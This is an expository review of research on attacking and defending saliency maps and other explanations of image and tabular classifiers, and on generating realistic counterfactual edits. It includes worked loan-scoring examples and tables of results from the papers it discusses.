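The attack takes repeated sign steps, like an attack on the label, but each step increases a measure of how much the saliency map has changed. One version of the measure increases as the pixels that ranked highest at the start lose importance. Another increases as the map's centre of mass moves, and a third increases as importance concentrates in a region the attacker chooses. No pixel may change by more than ε, and the attack returns only images that keep their original label.

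Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs. Randomly adding or subtracting 8 brightness levels (out of 255) at every pixel pushed more than 70% of the 1,000 most salient pixels out of the top 1,000. The maps kept their overall shape, so a viewer would find them less changed than they appear from the overlap figure. Deliberate attacks did much more damage, and the one that moved a map's centre of mass changed the maps most visibly. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack, but not immune. Explanations that point to influential training images were also fragile. An attack of the same size left, on average, only two of the five most influential images in the top five.

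A small example shows how a map can change while the score stays the same. Suppose a bank counts either income or years employed, whichever helps the applicant more:

f(x) = max(2·x1, 0.8·x3) − x2.

An applicant with income 0.21, debt 0.90 and years employed 0.5 scores 0.42 − 0.90 = −0.48. The gradient is (2, −1, 0), so the map shows income and debt. If she instead reports an income of 0.19 and a debt of 0.88, her score is still 0.40 − 0.88 = −0.48. But the 0.40 now comes from her years employed instead of her income, and the gradient is (0, −1, 0.8). Both maps are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise argue that the saliency method measures the sensitivity accurately at both images in their attacks, and that the fragility is a property of the network.

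Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. They minimise

‖h(x′) − target map‖² + γ·‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation, g is the network's output and γ sets how strongly the output must stay the same. With the map of a cat photograph as the target, a dog photograph keeps its label but gets the cat's map. They tested six explanation methods on the network VGG-16, with 100 images each. Every image kept its label, and the output typically moved by about 0.001.

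These attacks use the network's weights and take hundreds or thousands of steps. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, need only the network's predictions and maps, and a single step. They find the runner-up class for the original image, take a photograph that the network confidently assigns to that class, and compute its map. They then blend that photograph's most salient values into the original image:

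new value = (1 − α)·original value + α·value from the other photograph.

Pesce and colleagues varied α from 0.03 to 0.15 and blended in 1% to 80% of the values with positive attributions. On a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, this changed the maps considerably more than random noise did. But with α = 0.15, a single value can move by up to 38 brightness levels, far more than the 8 in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments. They also measured success by adding up the changes over the whole map. That sum can be large when a map merely becomes noisier, so a large sum does not show that a viewer would draw a different conclusion.

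A manipulated map matters most when someone acts on it, as when a doctor uses it to decide where to take a biopsy. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, point out that an attacker may also want to change the label. If a doctor misreads a scan that the model classifies correctly, the attacker can try to change the model's label to match the doctor's mistake. A suitable explanation might even convince an expert that a wrong label is right.

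### Curvature limits the damage

The map is itself a gradient, so an attacker who wants to change it by following derivatives needs the derivative of a gradient. For a small change δ,

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ H·δ,

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero and nobody can change the gradient map by changing the input. In a ReLU network H is also zero except at the borders between linear pieces, where the gradient jumps, so it gives the attacker no hint of where those borders are. Both Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus,

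softplus(t) = log(1 + exp(βt))/β,

while they compute the attack, and then test the result on the original network. The larger β is, the more sharply softplus bends around zero and the closer it comes to a ReLU.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that high dimension makes the problem worse. Their simplest example is a score of the form q(w·x), where q is a curved function. A sign step of size ε changes every derivative by the same proportion, which grows with ε times the L1 norm of w. That norm can be large when there are many pixels. Because the proportion is the same for every pixel, the map only becomes brighter or darker, and the ranking of pixels doesn't change. Changing the ranking takes at least two units that respond to different features, as in the bank's choice between income and years employed.

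Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on the damage for softplus networks. Let n(x) be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let d be the length of the shortest path from x to x′ along the surface on which the score stays constant. As long as the gradient near x does not become too small,

‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ |λ|·d ≤ β·C·d,

where λ is the largest curvature of that surface and C depends on the network's weights. Two images can be close in a straight line but far apart along a winding surface, which gives the attacker more room. Lowering β tightens the limit. As β grows towards a true ReLU, the limit becomes infinite.

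The defence is to keep using the ReLU network for decisions but compute the map from a softplus copy, with β around 1. For the bank's maximum, softplus with β = 100 gives income a derivative of 1.76 on the first application and 0.24 on the second. With β = 1 the two values are 1.01 and 0.99, so the manipulation barely changes the map. In the experiments, lowering β brought back the original maps. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could attack the smoothed map directly, but with much less success. Averaging the gradients of noisy copies protected the maps about as well, but took 10 to 50 times as many gradient computations.

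The stable map doesn't match the rule the bank applied. With β = 1, it gives income and years employed about half their weight each, although the bank counts only one of them. The split is still a fair description of a near tie.

### Changing the model and keeping its decisions

A company that wants to hide how its model works can tamper with the model instead of the input. Suppose the bank from the earlier sections also records savings, and every real applicant's savings are exactly half their income. If the bank replaces 2·(income) in its score with 4·(savings), every real applicant gets the same result as before, but the saliency map gives income a value of zero.

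*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a general version of this fact. A function defined on the data manifold can be extended to the surrounding space with arbitrary derivatives in the directions perpendicular to the manifold. Since the manifold of realistic images has far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, most directions are perpendicular to it, and real data do not constrain most of the gradient. Differentiating the gap between two class scores removes any function added to every score, but it does not help here, because the gap can also have arbitrary derivatives off the manifold.

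Explanations that query the model at altered inputs have a similar weakness. LIME and SHAP both generate many variants of an input, record the model's outputs and fit a simple linear model to those outputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) noticed that these variants look unlike real data. They trained a detector to tell the two apart and used it to build a classifier that decides purely by race or sex on inputs that look real, but by a harmless decoy feature on inputs that look like variants. The table shows how often the explanations ranked the decoy, instead of the sensitive feature, as most important, and how often the classifier made the same decision on held-out data as one that always uses the sensitive feature.

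| Data | Bias hidden from LIME | Same decisions, LIME version | Bias hidden from SHAP | Same decisions, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (defendants) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

LIME fails completely on the first two datasets. Fooling SHAP requires the classifier to depart from the biased rule more often, in up to a quarter of decisions. The attack also depends on how good the detector is. When Slack and colleagues used weak detectors, both methods correctly ranked race as the most important feature, so an auditor who could generate realistic variants should be much harder to fool.

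A short round of further training can misdirect Grad-CAM, which builds its map at a late layer. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) fine-tune ImageNet networks for a single pass through the data with a second loss term that pulls the map towards a fixed pattern, a border covering 28 of its 49 cells. The usual loss term preserves accuracy. As a defence, they build the map from the gradient of the true class's score minus the average of the other classes' scores. This suits an attack aimed at single scores, but an attacker could also aim the same training at the contrastive map, and that would be a harder test.

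### Alignment between the image and its gradient

Adversarial training was designed to protect labels, yet it also changes the maps. Ordinary networks tend to have speckled gradients, while those of adversarially trained networks often show recognisable parts of the object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered an explanation that starts from a linear score with no constant term, f(x) = w·x. The L2 distance from x to the decision boundary is

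|w·x|/‖w‖.

They define the alignment between an input and its map as

|x·∇f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖,

which is the length of x times the cosine of the angle between the two, ignoring its sign. The gradient of this score is w, so the two quantities are equal. An input of a given length can only be far from the boundary if its map resembles it.

The equality fails when the score has a constant term, as the loan score 2·x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3 − 0.75 does. The table compares the refused applicant, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), with an approved one, (0.8, 0.2, 0.5).

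| Applicant | Alignment | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.109 | 0.436 |
| Approved | 0.720 | 0.393 |

The refused applicant is further from the boundary, although her alignment is much lower. Etmann and colleagues show that the distance can exceed the alignment by at most the absolute value of the constant divided by ‖w‖, which is 0.327 here. The refused applicant's distance exceeds her alignment by exactly this amount.

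ReLU networks behave similarly. If a network has no bias terms (the constants added inside each layer), doubling the input doubles every score. The estimated distance to the boundary then equals the alignment, as long as the alignment is computed with the gradient of the gap between the top score and the nearest competing score. With biases, each linear piece has its own constant, and the distance can exceed the alignment by that constant divided by the length of the gradient. An ordinary saliency map of one class score adds a further error, which depends on the angle between that score's gradient and the gradient of the gap.

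To test the idea, Etmann and colleagues made networks more robust by penalising large loss gradients, a method related to adversarial training. Across versions of an ImageNet network, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. Within a single network, alignment and distance were strongly correlated across digits but not visibly correlated across ImageNet photographs. The argument can therefore help explain why robust networks have better-looking maps on average, but a clear map of one photograph does not show that the photograph is hard to attack.

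Part of the ImageNet trend may also come from the networks becoming closer to linear. As robustness increased, the alignment term rose from less than 55% to almost 85% of the upper limit on the distance.

Alignment is a questionable measure of a good explanation. It is highest when the map is a copy of the image, which would reveal nothing about the decision. Highlighting a black area where a missing stroke matters also doesn't increase it, because a pixel value of zero contributes nothing to the product.

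### Why training against L-infinity attacks makes maps sparse

These maps are also sparse, meaning that few pixels have large derivatives. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Their training objective is the sum of three terms: the usual loss on the training data, the average amount by which an attacker with budget ε could push the score in the wrong direction, and λ times a penalty on large weights. When ε is small and limits the change to each pixel, the attacker can push the score by ε times the gradient's L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute derivatives, so training penalises that sum.

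The bank's savings record shows why this favours sparse maps. Each real applicant gets the same score from every pair of weights in which half the weight on savings plus the other weight equals 2.

| Weight on income | Weight on savings | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Training against L-infinity attacks favors the first row, which puts no weight on savings, while training against L2 attacks favors the second, which spreads the weight over both features.

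The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks that separate two classes. The numbers of data points and neurons grow without limit, while ε and λ shrink to zero at matching rates. For example, with n data points and n neurons, ε and λ could both equal n^(−1/3). Some subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimizes the sum of the average L1 norm of its gradient and a complexity measure corresponding to the weight penalty.

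These conditions do not match practice. Real networks are deeper, real budgets do not shrink to zero, and the objective matches standard adversarial training only for particular losses. The theorem also requires every input in the region to be possible, whereas realistic images occupy a thin manifold. (The savings example breaks this condition too.) For cross-entropy, the usual loss, this requirement means that only one score function has the lowest expected loss, namely the logarithm of the odds between the two classes. As the budget shrinks to zero, the L1 penalty therefore has no effect on which function is learned. At a realistic budget, the penalty still trades some accuracy of fit for smaller derivatives, so the mechanism may well be right, but for this loss the evidence has to come from experiments.

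Experiments by Lunk and colleagues support this explanation. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different attack budgets, using five random seeds for each, and also examined existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. On both datasets, adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the gradients and increased the share of derivatives below a fixed threshold. That share would rise even if every derivative shrank by the same factor, so it is more convincing that Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall scale, also rose with the budget. Neither training against L2 attacks nor a stronger penalty on weights increased Hoyer sparsity, as one would expect if the L1 norm is responsible. Even small budgets made the maps sparser while keeping accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

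### Adding smoothing or guidance to adversarial training

Sparse saliency maps are not necessarily stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with a filter that blurs the feature maps after the network's first block. The table compares this combination with ordinary training and with adversarial training alone, using plain gradient maps. The Gini index measures sparsity, and a higher value means a sparser map. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the model's scores, and lower is better.

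| Data | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | Output instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | With blurring | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | With blurring | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
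| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | With blurring | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less sensitive to random noise in the image, but less stable relative to the scores. Blurring recovered over half of the lost stability on clothing images and ImageNette (a small subset of ImageNet), but almost none on CIFAR-10. The ordinary networks' maps were still the most stable by this measure on all three datasets. In a user study, 65 participants found the blurred networks' maps more sufficient and trustworthy, which is evidence that the maps are more convincing but doesn't show that they are more accurate.

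A saliency map can be stable under attack and still highlight the wrong region. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this objection to earlier methods that only keep the map stable, in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. Their training loss penalises changes in the prediction and the Grad-CAM map when an attacker alters the image. It also penalises differences between the map and a mask that marks the meaningful region. They report 37% better accuracy under attack than competing methods, with 16% more training time.

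However, rewarding a network for producing the right map weakens the map as evidence. Piland and colleagues' attack also trains a network to match its map to a target, differing mainly in that the target is the border rather than the object. After such training, a map that highlights the object may show only that the network has learned to produce that map. It is more informative to run independent tests, such as checking whether removing the highlighted region changes the prediction or whether the network performs better on unfamiliar kinds of image. Chen and colleagues used both kinds of test and report improvements.

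### Cleaner maps and truer maps

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes the clear maps of robust networks to off-manifold robustness. A model is off-manifold robust if noise perpendicular to the data manifold changes its output much less than noise in all directions does. Its gradient is on-manifold if little of the gradient's squared length is perpendicular to the manifold. For very small noise, the two properties are identical. A small disturbance u changes the output by about g·u, where g is the gradient. Averaged over random noise, the square of this change is proportional to ‖g‖², and the part due to perpendicular noise is proportional to the squared length of g's perpendicular component. Off-manifold robustness therefore compares the same two squared lengths as the definition of an on-manifold gradient.

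Savings are always half of income, so in any realistic change, income moves by twice as much as savings. The weights (1.6, 0.8) point exactly in this direction. The part perpendicular to it makes up a fifth of the squared length of (2, 0) and four fifths for (0, 4), the version that hides income. Off-manifold robustness would therefore rule out the bank's trick. But the sparsest weights differ from the on-manifold weights, so "cleaner" can mean either sparser or closer to the manifold, and these two goals can conflict.

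Standard robust training uses no explicit description of the data manifold, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that it still removes variation off the manifold first. The robustness term discourages variation in the output everywhere, but the ordinary loss needs the output to vary between real images of different classes, and off-manifold variation does nothing to lower that loss. In their experiments, networks trained with gradient penalties, noise or adversarial attacks were all more robust off the manifold. Networks with greater off-manifold robustness also had gradients closer to those of generative models, the paper's measure of how natural a gradient looks. They distinguish weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, which affect accuracy and the look of the maps differently.

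They also prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier highlights only the signal, meaning the parts of an image that carry information about the class. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, this classifier's gradient ignores the background. Its map therefore reflects the task as much as the model. But if boats in the data nearly always appear on water, the water is part of the signal, and a clean map may rightly highlight it.

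Some evidence suggests that the maps of robust networks are more accurate as well as cleaner. In Shah and colleagues' tests, large derivatives marked informative pixels much more reliably in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. It is less certain whether clean maps make a network robust. Srinivas and colleagues cite a study by Ganz and colleagues in which training gradients to look natural made networks more robust. Etmann and colleagues had suggested a penalty that rewards alignment, but warned that it would also shrink the gradient, and a smaller gradient itself protects a network. An experiment to isolate the effect of alignment would therefore have to hold the size of the gradient constant. A cleaner map alone does not make a network robust, since smoothing the explanation after training also cleans the map but leaves every adversarial example in place.

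A saliency map of a robust network explains only that network, even if the map is faithful. On ImageNette, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%, so the ordinary and robust networks must disagree on at least a quarter of the test photographs. A bank or hospital can therefore use the robust network's maps to explain its decisions if it deploys that network, but not if it keeps the ordinary one for its higher accuracy.

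## Making decision-flipping edits realistic

The smallest edit that flips a model's decision can be useful advice when the input is a loan application, but for a photograph it is usually faint noise. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a portrait that a network classifies as not blond. Changing the pixels along the gradient makes the network 99% confident that the person is blond, but the hair looks the same. An edit that explains the decision to a viewer would have to lighten the hair.

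### Why pixel gradients leave the data manifold

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the data manifold as a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels, thickened slightly to allow for noise. They define a counterfactual as the point in this thin layer closest to the original image that the classifier assigns to the target class with a chosen confidence, measuring distance along the surface instead of straight through pixel space. Rotating a handwritten digit slightly can change many pixels a lot, but it is a short move along the surface because all the digits on the way are realistic.

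The pixel gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary and likely to be nearly perpendicular to the data surface too. Real images hardly constrain the classifier's derivatives in directions that lead off this surface, so a tiny step off it can greatly change the score.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples almost always leave the manifold, but that others stay on it and look like real transformations of the original image. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used artificial images whose true label a program can recompute after every edit. Attacks restricted to the coordinates that generate those images had only limited success. Much of a network's weakness therefore seems to lie off the manifold, but a realistic edit can still cause a genuine mistake.

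### Attacking a robust classifier

Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to changes off the manifold, so an attack on a robust network has to change something visible. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, use this to compute explanations by searching within a fixed distance of the original for the image with the highest probability of the target class. The search reached high confidence on an ordinary ResNet-50 without adding any visible feature of the target class, but on robust versions of the same network it had to add such features.

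The norm still matters, because L2 edits spread into the background and L1 edits turned single pixels unnatural colours. Boreiko and colleagues chose a compromise, L1.5, which is the general norm with p = 1.5. For a linear score, the size of the best change to each feature is proportional to its derivative under L2 and to the square of its derivative under L1.5, so L1.5 edits concentrate more on the most sensitive features. For the refused loan applicant, the smallest L1.5 edit to income, debt and years employed is (+0.438, −0.110, +0.027), between the L2 edit (+0.381, −0.190, +0.095) and the L1 edit (+0.5, 0, 0).

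Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged edits to 94 photographs. The table shows how often they said that each kind of edit had a given quality.

| Norm | Realistic | Adds meaningful features of the target class | Subtle but understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| L1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| L2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

L1.5 was the best compromise, but its edits were still judged unrealistic more often than not. The strength of adversarial training matters too. On CIFAR-10, training against L2 changes of 0.1 was too weak to give meaningful edits. Training against changes of 0.25 to 0.75 worked well, but raising the size to 1 brought back some artefacts.

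The edits were most useful for finding mistakes in what the network had learned. When the target was "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, the edits kept adding marks that looked like text. Boreiko and colleagues checked the 1,300 training images for this class and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the same photo agency. They then added that agency's watermark to test images. The robust network's precision for the class (the share of its "Granny Smith" labels that were correct) fell from 61.1% to 43.8%, and an ordinary ResNet-50's fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. Because this test used none of the generated edits, it is strong evidence that the marks in them reflected something the network used. It also shows that a robust network can expose a flaw that ordinary networks share.

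Such agreement isn't guaranteed, and robustness lowers accuracy. The robust network's accuracy on ImageNet was 57.5%, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary one. The advantage of using a robust network is that no second model influences the picture. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) avoids generative models for this reason, so the classifier itself has to learn which changes are meaningful.

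### Searching in a generator's coordinates

A generative model makes it possible to explain an ordinary classifier without retraining it. Dombrowski and colleagues use a normalising flow, an invertible network that converts each image x into a code z of the same length and back again. If g turns codes into images, the search runs as follows:

1. Compute the code of the original image, z = g⁻¹(x).
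2. Move the code along the gradient of the target class's probability, z ← z + λ·∇f_t(g(z)), where the derivatives are with respect to z.
3. Stop when the probability exceeds the chosen confidence, and return the image g(z).

The only difference from an ordinary gradient attack is the choice of coordinates. Let J be the table of derivatives of the image with respect to the code. By the chain rule, a small step in the code changes the image by approximately

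λ·J·Jᵀ·∇f,

where ∇f is now the pixel gradient. The factor J·Jᵀ makes the difference. A well-trained flow generates images that vary a lot along the data surface and very little across it, so J is large in the first kind of direction and small in the second.

Suppose changing the code by 1 moves the image by 1 along the surface or by 0.1 across it, depending on the direction of the change. Suppose also that the pixel gradient is 1 along the surface and 20 across it. A gradient step in pixels then moves the image 20 times as far across the surface as along it. A gradient step in the code multiplies these two components by 1² and 0.1², so the image moves 1 along the surface and 0.2 across it. With the same classifier, the edit now mostly stays among realistic images.

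On portraits, the edits lightened the hair. Simpler classifiers usually assigned the new label to the edited images, but not to adversarial examples. The adversarial examples were as close to the training images as the originals were when measured in pixels, but further away when measured between codes, which supports the claim that they had left the manifold. The simpler classifiers' agreement shows that the edited hair looks blond, but it doesn't show that the original network relied on hair.

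Edits can also reveal things that a saliency map cannot. If every circle in a dataset is twice as large as every square, a classifier may use size instead of shape. A saliency map can only highlight the existing object, while a counterfactual would show a larger square or a smaller circle.

Flows need a lot of memory for large images because every layer must be as large as the image. The preprint by Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) therefore also uses autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which have shorter codes. These shorter codes can lose information, and an edit cannot show details that the code does not represent. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies the same kind of gradient step to any generator with a suitable code.

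Editing short codes also weakens the guarantee that images stay realistic. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) argues that an ordinary generator can distort the shape of the data, so a straight step between two good codes may pass through unrealistic images. It proposes steps that account for this distortion.

### Plausible edits and faithful edits

A generator can hide which features a score depends on. In the example of the bank that records savings, every real applicant's savings are half their income, so a generator trained on the bank's data has one coordinate that changes both. Suppose the bank's score puts a weight of 4 on savings and 0 on income. If only these two features can change, the smallest edit that gets the refused applicant approved raises her savings from 0.1 to 0.35 and leaves her income at 0.2, a combination no real applicant has.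 The search through the generator instead raises her savings to 0.35 and her income to 0.7, even though income doesn't affect the score.

The second edit is realistic, but half of it is irrelevant to the bank's formula. It would be the same if the bank put all the weight on income. The generator correctly models how income and savings vary together, so the edit doesn't show which of them the bank uses.

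*Counterfactual Training* distinguishes two goals for counterfactuals, plausibility and faithfulness. A counterfactual is plausible if it is likely among real examples of the target class, and faithful if it is likely under the distribution the model has learned for that class. A method can produce plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so plausibility alone is poor evidence that the model has learned anything sensible.

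### Passing an attack through a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) presents ACE, a two-stage method that uses only the last few of these steps, as a filter between the attacker and the classifier.

The first stage repeatedly attacks the image through the filter. It adds a little noise to the current image,

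noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a slightly below 1 means little noise. The diffusion model removes the noise, and the classifier receives the cleaned image. ACE then differentiates through both networks and changes the original pixels to lower the loss for the target class, with a penalty on distance from the starting image. It does this 50 times. The filter removes most fine patterns, so the attack has to find changes that survive denoising.

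The second stage removes unnecessary changes. In a portrait, the filter might alter the hair while the attack adds a smile. ACE marks the regions that changed most and adds noise again. At each denoising step, it replaces everything outside those regions with the original image at the same noise level, so the final picture differs from the original only inside them.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on portraits from CelebA and the higher-resolution CelebA HQ, and on traffic scenes from BDD100k, where the classifier decides whether a car should go forward or slow down. They compared it with their earlier method, DiME, which uses the classifier to guide the diffusion model directly.

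The table uses ACE with an L1 penalty. Realism is the distance between edited images and a separate set of real ones, so that unchanged pixels do not artificially improve the score. Similarity compares each edited image with its original, using a face-recognition network for portraits and a general image network for traffic. COUT ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when copying only the most changed pixels into the original flips the decision.

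| Images and decision | Method | Realism (lower is better) | Similarity | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | DiME | 4.89 | 0.729 | 0.526 |
| | ACE | 3.97 | 0.874 | 0.783 |
| CelebA, age | DiME | 5.89 | 0.671 | 0.444 |
| | ACE | 4.12 | 0.782 | 0.718 |
| CelebA HQ, smile | DiME | 27.7 | 0.673 | 0.650 |
| | ACE | 20.2 | 0.894 | 0.550 |
| BDD100k, forward or slow down | DiME | 11.40 | 0.946 | 0.244 |
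| | ACE | 6.25 | 0.997 | 0.745 |

ACE flipped at least 95% of decisions on these datasets but did much worse on ImageNet. With the L1 penalty, it flipped 47% of decisions between zebra and sorrel (a kind of horse), 77% between cheetah and cougar, and 85% between two breeds of cat. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that the ImageNet classifier also uses context, which makes some target classes unsuitable for a given picture.

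To save time, ACE filters its edits with a shortened denoising schedule, and the attack can partly adapt to this filter. Passing the edited smiles through the full schedule instead, without the second stage, lowered the flip rate from 99.97% to 93.37%, so a few edits seem to depend on details of the shortened filter.

Two small experiments with real faces provide better evidence that the edits show what the classifier responds to. Many edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, so the researchers photographed someone without and then with a frown, and the classifier's answer changed from young to old. Other edits suggested that the classifier associated high cheekbones with smiling. It labeled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. No generator produced these photographs, so a generator cannot have caused the errors, but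 a few photographs cannot show how common such errors are.

### When realism hides the classifier's behaviour

In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) let the user directly control named concepts, such as "smiling". Their method, C-VCE, builds a layer of these concepts into the diffusion model. The user changes a concept, and the model redraws the regions where a classifier's gradient for that concept is large. When adding smiles, C-VCE changed pixels 31% less on average than L-DVCE, which follows a classifier's gradient. C-VCE flipped 97.9% of labels, and L-DVCE flipped 99.8%.

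Adding beards to women, who almost never have them in CelebA, gave a very different result. L-DVCE changed the classifier's output to "beard" in 74.8% of cases, though the beards looked pasted on. C-VCE did so in only 1.3%, because its generator reproduces the correlations in the data and mostly suppressed the edit.

Oueslati and colleagues count this as an advantage because C-VCE avoids unrealistic pictures, but it is a serious limitation for someone investigating how the classifier treats unusual inputs. L-DVCE's unrealistic pictures show that the classifier can detect a beard on a woman's face, while someone who saw only C-VCE's realistic ones might conclude that it never does. C-VCE's flip rate here is 73.6 percentage points lower than L-DVCE's.

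A generator can also make changes that aren't needed to flip the classifier's decision. *Counter-DECEIVR* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2026) explains deepfake detectors by editing a fake face until the detector labels it real. It uses a pretrained image generator to convert the face to noise and back, adding the detector's gradient during the second half of the process. The detector's Grad-CAM map limits most of the editing to regions that mattered to the original decision.

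On one standard deepfake dataset, Counter-DECEIVR flipped 99.8% of an EfficientNet detector's decisions, with a COUT of 0.815. A generator fine-tuned for the task flipped 98.3%, with a COUT of 0.437. ACE flipped only 55.0%, with a COUT of −0.095. Ntrougkas and colleagues argue that ACE adds too little noise to make large edits, so its changes stay close to adversarial ones.

Stronger editing can also introduce changes that don't come from the detector. In one example, Counter-DECEIVR removed a person's glasses, which the researchers attribute to the generator's tendency to produce typical faces. As a control, they reconstructed the images without any guided steps, and none of the decisions flipped, so converting the images to noise and back did not cause the flips on its own. The redrawing still could have, because the control also kept the generator from departing from the original. A better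 control would let the generator redraw the face with the detector's gradient switched off. Putting the glasses back and running the detector again would test whether removing them affected the decision.

### Starting from the classifier's own features

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, try to make edits more faithful by choosing the target inside the classifier. An image classifier usually turns an image into a list of features and then computes its scores as weighted sums of them. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat in feature space, even if it is highly curved in pixel space. If w·z + b is the difference between the two scores, the method, Mirror-CFE, moves the features z to

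z − 2k·(w·z + b)·w/‖w‖².

At k = 0.5, the new features lie on the boundary. This edit is DeepFool's step applied to features instead of pixels, and it is exact when there are two classes. At k = 1, the new features are the mirror image of the original ones across the boundary, and the two classes have swapped probabilities. If the loan applicant's three entries were such features, k = 0.5 would raise her score from −1 to 0, and k = 1 would raise it to 1.

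A second network, the decoder, turns the new features into an image. Chowdhury and colleagues first trained it with a penalty on distance from the original image, and the decoder learned to add invisible adversarial noise. They then replaced the penalty with one that keeps distances between images roughly in proportion to distances between their features.

The Mirror-CFE paper measures faithfulness by giving the finished picture back to the classifier and comparing its features and probabilities with the intended ones. This checks that the picture represents the chosen point in feature space, but it does not check every visible detail, because many pictures can have similar features and the decoder determines which one is produced. The measure cannot compare Mirror-CFE with the other methods tested, because those methods have no intended features.

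A separate test blurs each edited image to remove adversarial noise and checks whether the new label remains. The table shows the results for handwritten digits and microscope images of blood cells. "First flip" means just past the boundary, and "reflection" means k = 1. PGD is an ordinary repeated gradient attack.

| Images | Method | New label before blurring | New label after blurring | Average pixel change |
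|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | PGD | 100% | 74% | 0.42 |
| | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 100% | 99% | 0.16 |
| | Mirror-CFE, reflection | 100% | 99% | 0.26 |
| Blood cells | PGD | 99% | 99% | 0.11 |
| | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 99% | 99% | 0.05 |
| | Mirror-CFE, reflection | 99% | 98% | 0.14 |

The blur test detects some adversarial edits to digits but seems to miss them on blood cells, where even PGD's edits pass. Chowdhury and colleagues describe their own first-flip example for blood cells as adversarial. Moving from the first flip to the reflection makes the change easier to see but nearly triples the average pixel change, so the most visible explanation is no longer close to the smallest edit that flips the decision.

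### Training the model to have plausible counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Training* changes the model instead of correcting its edits afterwards. During training, a program searches for counterfactuals of the current model and compares each one with a real example of the target class. The training loss then adds two main terms to the usual classification loss:

- The first rewards a higher target-class score for the real example and a lower one for the counterfactual. If the model currently accepts an implausible input as a good example of the class, this term teaches it not to.
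- The second uses unfinished counterfactuals that are still within a small L-infinity distance of the original. The model has to keep assigning them the original label, as in adversarial training. These attacked inputs cost almost nothing extra, because the counterfactual search has already produced them.

The table compares small neural networks with and without this training. Implausibility is the average L1 distance between a counterfactual and real examples of the target class. A search succeeds if it reaches that class within the allowed number of steps.

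| Data | Reduction in implausibility | Successful searches, ordinary training | Successful searches, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial concentric circles | 59% | 51% | 100% |
| California house prices | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 100% | 72% |
| Adult income | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | 100% | 100% |

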